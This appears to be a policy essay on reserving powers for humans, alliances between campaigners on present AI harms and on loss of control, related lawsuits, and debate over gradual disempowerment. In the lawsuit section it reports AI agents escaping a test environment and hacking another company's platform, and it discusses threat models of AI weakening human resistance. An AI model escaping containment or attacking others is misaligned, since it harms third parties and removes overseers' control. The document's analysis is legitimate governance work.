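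People can also abuse the powers reserved for them. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, used this argument in September 2025 when he presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Software has no relatives whose firms it might favour. But the decree that set up the arrangement made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so a politician kept the legal power. Whoever controls such a system can still favour a bidder, for instance by setting the criteria it applies, and might need fewer accomplices to do so.

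For the same reason, a list that reserved only the highest offices could be dangerous. If the law required a human president but let AI run the police, the army and the prisons, the president could have unlawful orders carried out without anyone else's cooperation. Reserving powers for humans protects the public only if humans must carry out some of the orders as well as give them, and if both jobs are divided among many people. The American policy on nuclear weapons is better in this respect than its soft wording suggests, because it refers to human actions in carrying out the president's decision. Human police officers can be brutal, and soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, but the possibility that they will refuse still limits rulers, and obedient machines would remove that limit.

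Competition between states affects some reserved powers much more than others. A country with slow, human courts might lose some investment to its neighbours, but their faster courts would not help them invade it. Armed forces that wait for human approval, however, may lose to those that do not. Speed matters less for nuclear weapons than for air defence, because a country whose submarines can survive a first strike has time to let people decide how to respond.

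Rivals would also have to trust one another to reserve launch decisions for humans, and that promise is very hard to check because software that recommends a launch can look much like software that orders one. A rule requiring several people to act at each step would be somewhat easier to verify, since inspectors could count the people and test whether a launch works without them. But neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors into its launch centres.

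## Alliances between campaigners on present harms and on loss of control

Any human-oversight mandate, including a list of powers reserved for people, needs supporters who will vote for it and defend it once it becomes expensive. Groups worried about loss of control are probably too few to do this alone. Consumer organisations, civil-rights groups, unions and professional bodies have campaigned on automated decisions for longer and have many more members, but they want human review for different reasons.

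### Different reasons to support one clause

In 2026 Washington State passed a law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision to deny a healthcare benefit. Khan (2026) notes in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, an overview of American oversight bills, that such measures often have broad coalitions behind them, including professional associations, consumer groups and other civil-society organisations.

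Consumer and civil-rights groups mainly want fair decisions. Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy organisation, published a model state law on AI in healthcare coverage decisions in August 2025. Such a group wants a physician involved as a means of preventing wrongful denials.

Unions and professional bodies want fair decisions too, but a clause like Washington's also protects their members' jobs and authority. Khan calls these provisions a vital protection against job loss. She adds that algorithms can replace workers' judgement even when nobody loses a job, which can leave workers with fewer skills, less say over decisions and eventually lower pay.

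Someone worried about gradual loss of control would value the clause because an insurer that needs physicians still depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. That dependence would matter to her even in years when the physicians rarely changed a decision.

The consumer group, the union and the campaigner on loss of control can all support the physician-review clause as long as physicians improve the decisions. Suppose a later AI system wrongly denies one patient in 1,000, and the physicians who review its work raise that to three because they overturn more good decisions than bad ones. The consumer group then has a reason to replace the clause with a right of appeal, but the union has a reason to keep it, at least until its members have other work. The campaigner on loss of control would keep it only if she thought the insurer's dependence on physicians was worth two extra wrongful denials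 per 1,000 patients.

### Where the campaigners disagree

The two groups already disagree about which functions the law should cover. Khan finds that most of the American bills cover healthcare, education, the public sector, journalism, critical infrastructure and criminal justice, where workers are organised or members of the public can point to a harm. Few people campaign for human review of corporate investment plans, although such plans probably matter more if Kulveit and colleagues are right. Many groups worried about loss of control would rather regulate the companies that develop the most capable models, and a clause about insurers does not affect those companies.

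Unions and patients also have different interests on cost, because reviewers' salaries go to union members but may raise patients' premiums. A halt to AI development would harm patients more than higher premiums if it delayed better diagnoses. Their interests also conflict over liability. A California bill, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. This is fair to a nurse who had little control over the system, but an injured patient might have nobody to sue unless the law also made the hospital or the developer responsible.

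Some campaigners on loss of control are more willing than consumer groups to seek promises from AI companies. In March 2026, dozens of protesters from the group Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, then went on to OpenAI and xAI. They wanted the chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause in developing the most advanced systems (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*).

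Public Citizen trusts the industry much less. When dozens of technology companies published an open letter about the dangers of AI, JB Branch, who directs Public Citizen's federal AI policy work, replied that the companies had fought "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and were now crying for help. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* covers the exchange.

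An agreement between companies could also be illegal. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business unlawfully agreed to slow AI development. If that claim succeeds, even campaigners who trust the companies will need legislation or a court order to get a joint pause.

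The deepest disagreement is about whether superhuman AI is a serious possibility. Khan calls artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive work, a "fantastical technology", and sees no clear evidence that AI is replacing jobs on a large scale. Someone who agrees with her may think any time spent on superhuman AI is wasted. But firms can hand over functions to any system that is good enough and cheap enough, so someone can share her scepticism about general intelligence and still worry about gradual loss of control.

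### Arguments for an alliance

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that dividing the debate into two camps was a mistake. The problems are connected, and the institutions countries build for present AI systems will influence how they deal with later ones. For example, a regulator that has learned to detect human oversight that exists in name only in insurance would have inspectors and legal powers it could use elsewhere.

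*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, argues that people who contrast "near-term" with "long-term" concerns are mixing up four separate questions: how capable the AI is, how soon its effects occur, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The distinction matters for gradual loss of control, which could begin with present systems but have its worst effects much later, and those effects are uncertain and possibly extreme. A campaigner against biased hiring tools might reject the forecast of extreme harm and still agree that firms are delegating too much to AI now.

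Experts' worries do not divide clearly between present harms and loss of control either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and disinformation and influence at 22.1%. Even the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as the 12.5% each risk would have received if choices had been spread evenly. Several of the leading concerns, especially power centralisation, matter to both kinds of campaigner.

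Present harms might also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI systems can worsen other threats to humanity through their social and political effects. This gives people worried about extinction a reason to care about these harms. The paper proposes mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they are, so it does not show which harms deserve the most attention.

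Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made the most practical proposal in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They recommended an "incompletely theorised agreement", legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for when people agree on what to do but disagree about why. A consumer group, a union and a group worried about extinction can all support the physician's review without first agreeing on whether superhuman AI is possible.

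While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, campaigners on present harms and on extreme risks argued for the same provision without a joint organisation or a shared theory. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, argued that the Act should cover general-purpose models. In 2023, Timnit Gebru and other researchers known for their work on present harms argued for this in a separate statement. The final Act includes duties for the providers of these models, although many other people also lobbied on the issue.

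Such an agreement is weakest when someone has to interpret it. If an insurer gives its physicians ten seconds to review each denial, the consumer group may ask for an audit of errors, the union for more staff, and the campaigner on loss of control for proof that the physicians could still do the work without AI. The insurer could meet only the cheapest demand and claim to have addressed the alliance's concerns. The partners could avoid this by writing a minimum review time, staffing levels and regular practice without AI into the clause while they still agree on it.

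### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of an alliance think warnings about extinction take attention away from people AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this view, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called such warnings "fearmongering narratives" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. A committee of the UK House of Lords also thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, though it could not rule out a catastrophe.

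*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites the committee and argues, on behalf of poorer countries, that when wealthy countries treat extinction as the most important risk, they can minimise future suffering while ignoring suffering that already exists. The article also criticises the usual focus on immediate harms for failing to capture what AI may do to people in the global South. A coalition of American consumer groups and safety researchers could overlook the same harms.

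*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses, step by step, the charge that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. In one version, this talk increases hype and investment, which cause the distraction. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, regulators would not necessarily do less about bias. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and advocate self-regulation could cause a real distraction. On this view, the charge is more convincing against corporate lobbying than against public discussion of extinction.

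Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such talk changes what people worry about. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

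Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group.

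| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only rating that fell was in May, when participants who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the higher chance of false alarms that comes with testing many hypotheses, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (a *p* value of 0.051 against 0.05). The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, but the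 June participants were all American, so this does not rule out an effect in Britain.

In the June experiment, participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence against the idea that alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. But a participant can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, while a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, a claim that could not be tested by showing headlines to individuals.

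### Joint campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, more than 120 civil-society organisations and unions signed an open letter against the European Commission's plans to reopen the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. They wanted the EU to keep the human-oversight duties it had already adopted, not to add new ones. The EU postponed those duties but kept the duty to register exempted systems, which digital-rights groups had also defended. The delay did not affect the most capable general-purpose models, so groups worried mainly about those models had less reason to join the campaign.

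The month before, the Future of Life Institute had published a very different appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. Its introduction mentioned economic obsolescence, disempowerment and lost civil liberties as well as extinction, so people with different worries could sign.

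The statement would have given people control over only one decision, whether to build superintelligence. It did not ask for human review of AI decisions and would have left existing uses of AI alone. Its brevity made it easy to sign but left open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. No ban followed, and the companies kept developing more capable models.

Unions and their allies have had more success in American state legislatures, where their demands are more modest. Washington has a law on healthcare denials, and in 2026 Rhode Island passed one that stops AI from replacing therapeutic functions but allows it to support mental healthcare. More demanding measures have been harder to pass. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, a union-sponsored bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.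 A 2026 bill, SB 947, would require reviewers to gather their own evidence about a worker before an employer acts on an algorithm's recommendation.

Legislators dropped some of the strongest provisions during negotiations. California's SB 1011 would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. According to Khan, an earlier version also banned performance targets that might pressure workers to accept the model's recommendations. Without that ban, an employer could let workers override the model but penalise them for the time it took. Khan thinks union contracts offer crucial templates for better laws because they can reflect how people use AI in a particular workplace.

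The most ambitious joint action is a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes them as a coalition of online-safety and consumer groups.

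The plaintiffs use the industry's warnings without trusting the industry. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the executives' own statements, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and adds that the companies are "not wrong". In a lawsuit, such statements become admissions that a company will find awkward to take back, even though a sceptic may regard them as marketing.

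The complaint also relies on recent incidents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's platform, and the plaintiffs say OpenAI did not discover this until days later. These plaintiffs therefore see loss of control as a present harm with an identifiable victim.

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to ban the development or deployment of AI systems more capable than each company's best on the day the plaintiffs sued. They also want it to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The second request would, in effect, make AI research a function reserved for humans. A company could try to comply by having an employee approve every experiment an AI proposed, so the court would have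 to decide how much a person must contribute before the research is no longer autonomous.

Neither request would directly limit gradual loss of control. Even if the plaintiffs won everything, banks and ministries could still hand more of their work to the models available in November 2026. A freeze would give legislators more time by slowing the improvements that make delegation attractive. But the coalition would need other laws to influence how institutions use the models they already have.

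On 13 November, Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the case and no response from any defendant. The plaintiffs must persuade a judge that developing AI is unlawful in itself, which seems much harder than showing that a company caused a particular injury. Florida's request in its own case against OpenAI is narrower. In September, the state asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November.

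California has sued OpenAI over the July attack without relying on any theory about superhuman AI. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. This argument may be a better basis for an alliance than the nonprofits' warnings of extinction, because someone who finds those warnings absurd can still want a company to supervise its tests. But the argument covers only failures of supervision, so a firm that delegates its strategy to a well-supervised, well-behaved agent is not negligent in this sense.

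### Whether political conflict could reverse the drift

These campaigns are small, but they are a reason to question the theory of gradual loss of control, which assumes that people will not stop it. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out most of the politics. In their scenarios, one harm makes the next more likely, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back.

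He supports this with past examples. English textile workers, known as Luddites, destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters struck and won contractual limits on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that today's threatened workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites. He also expects opposition from people whose jobs depend on AI companies, who might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" and defend the technology against those it has displaced.

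Jedlička expects countries to take different paths because their institutions differ. The EU's labour protections might reduce the harm from job losses, while China's government could restrict both AI and public debate about it. He also proposes the idea of a "social singularity", a point at which people's expectation of superhuman AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how companies develop it or governments regulate it. This could happen before anyone builds such a system, or prevent anyone from building one. The November lawsuit is a reaction of this kind, though it has not yet changed anything.

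His historical examples are less reassuring than they first appear. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and textile mills kept their looms. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, that the future could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest, and that people could still lose control permanently. He identifies ways history might branch but does not estimate how likely each is. His argument makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it does not show that people would win the conflict.

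Kulveit and colleagues had addressed part of this objection more than a year earlier. They argue that the gradual loss of control weakens strikes and protests, which people would use to resist it. A government with advanced AI might even predict unrest and shut it down before it exerts any pressure. Growing prosperity might also hide people's loss of influence, so many would see no reason to protest until most of it was gone.

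AI could make strikes less effective. Suppose a firm earns €10 million a week and its workers make a demand that would cost it €40 million. If a strike stops 80% of the business, the firm loses €8 million a week, and after five weeks the strike has cost it as much as the demand. If AI can keep 90% of the business running, the firm loses only €1 million a week, and the workers would have to strike for 40 weeks to reach the same point. They may be much angrier by then, as Jedlička expects, but they would have less bargaining power.

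The two arguments may therefore apply to different periods. Most firms and governments still depend heavily on people, and elections can still change policy. Swenson reports that the Democrats who won back Congress in November 2026 are stressing the need to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues' reply becomes stronger as automation spreads, especially if it reaches the police and the army. Resistance may work best before the harm is obvious to most voters, which gives campaigners with different motives a reason to cooperate early.

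The campaigners' early wins could also affect how much power people have later. For example, a law that makes an insurer employ enough physicians to examine every claim denial also preserves those physicians' power to strike.
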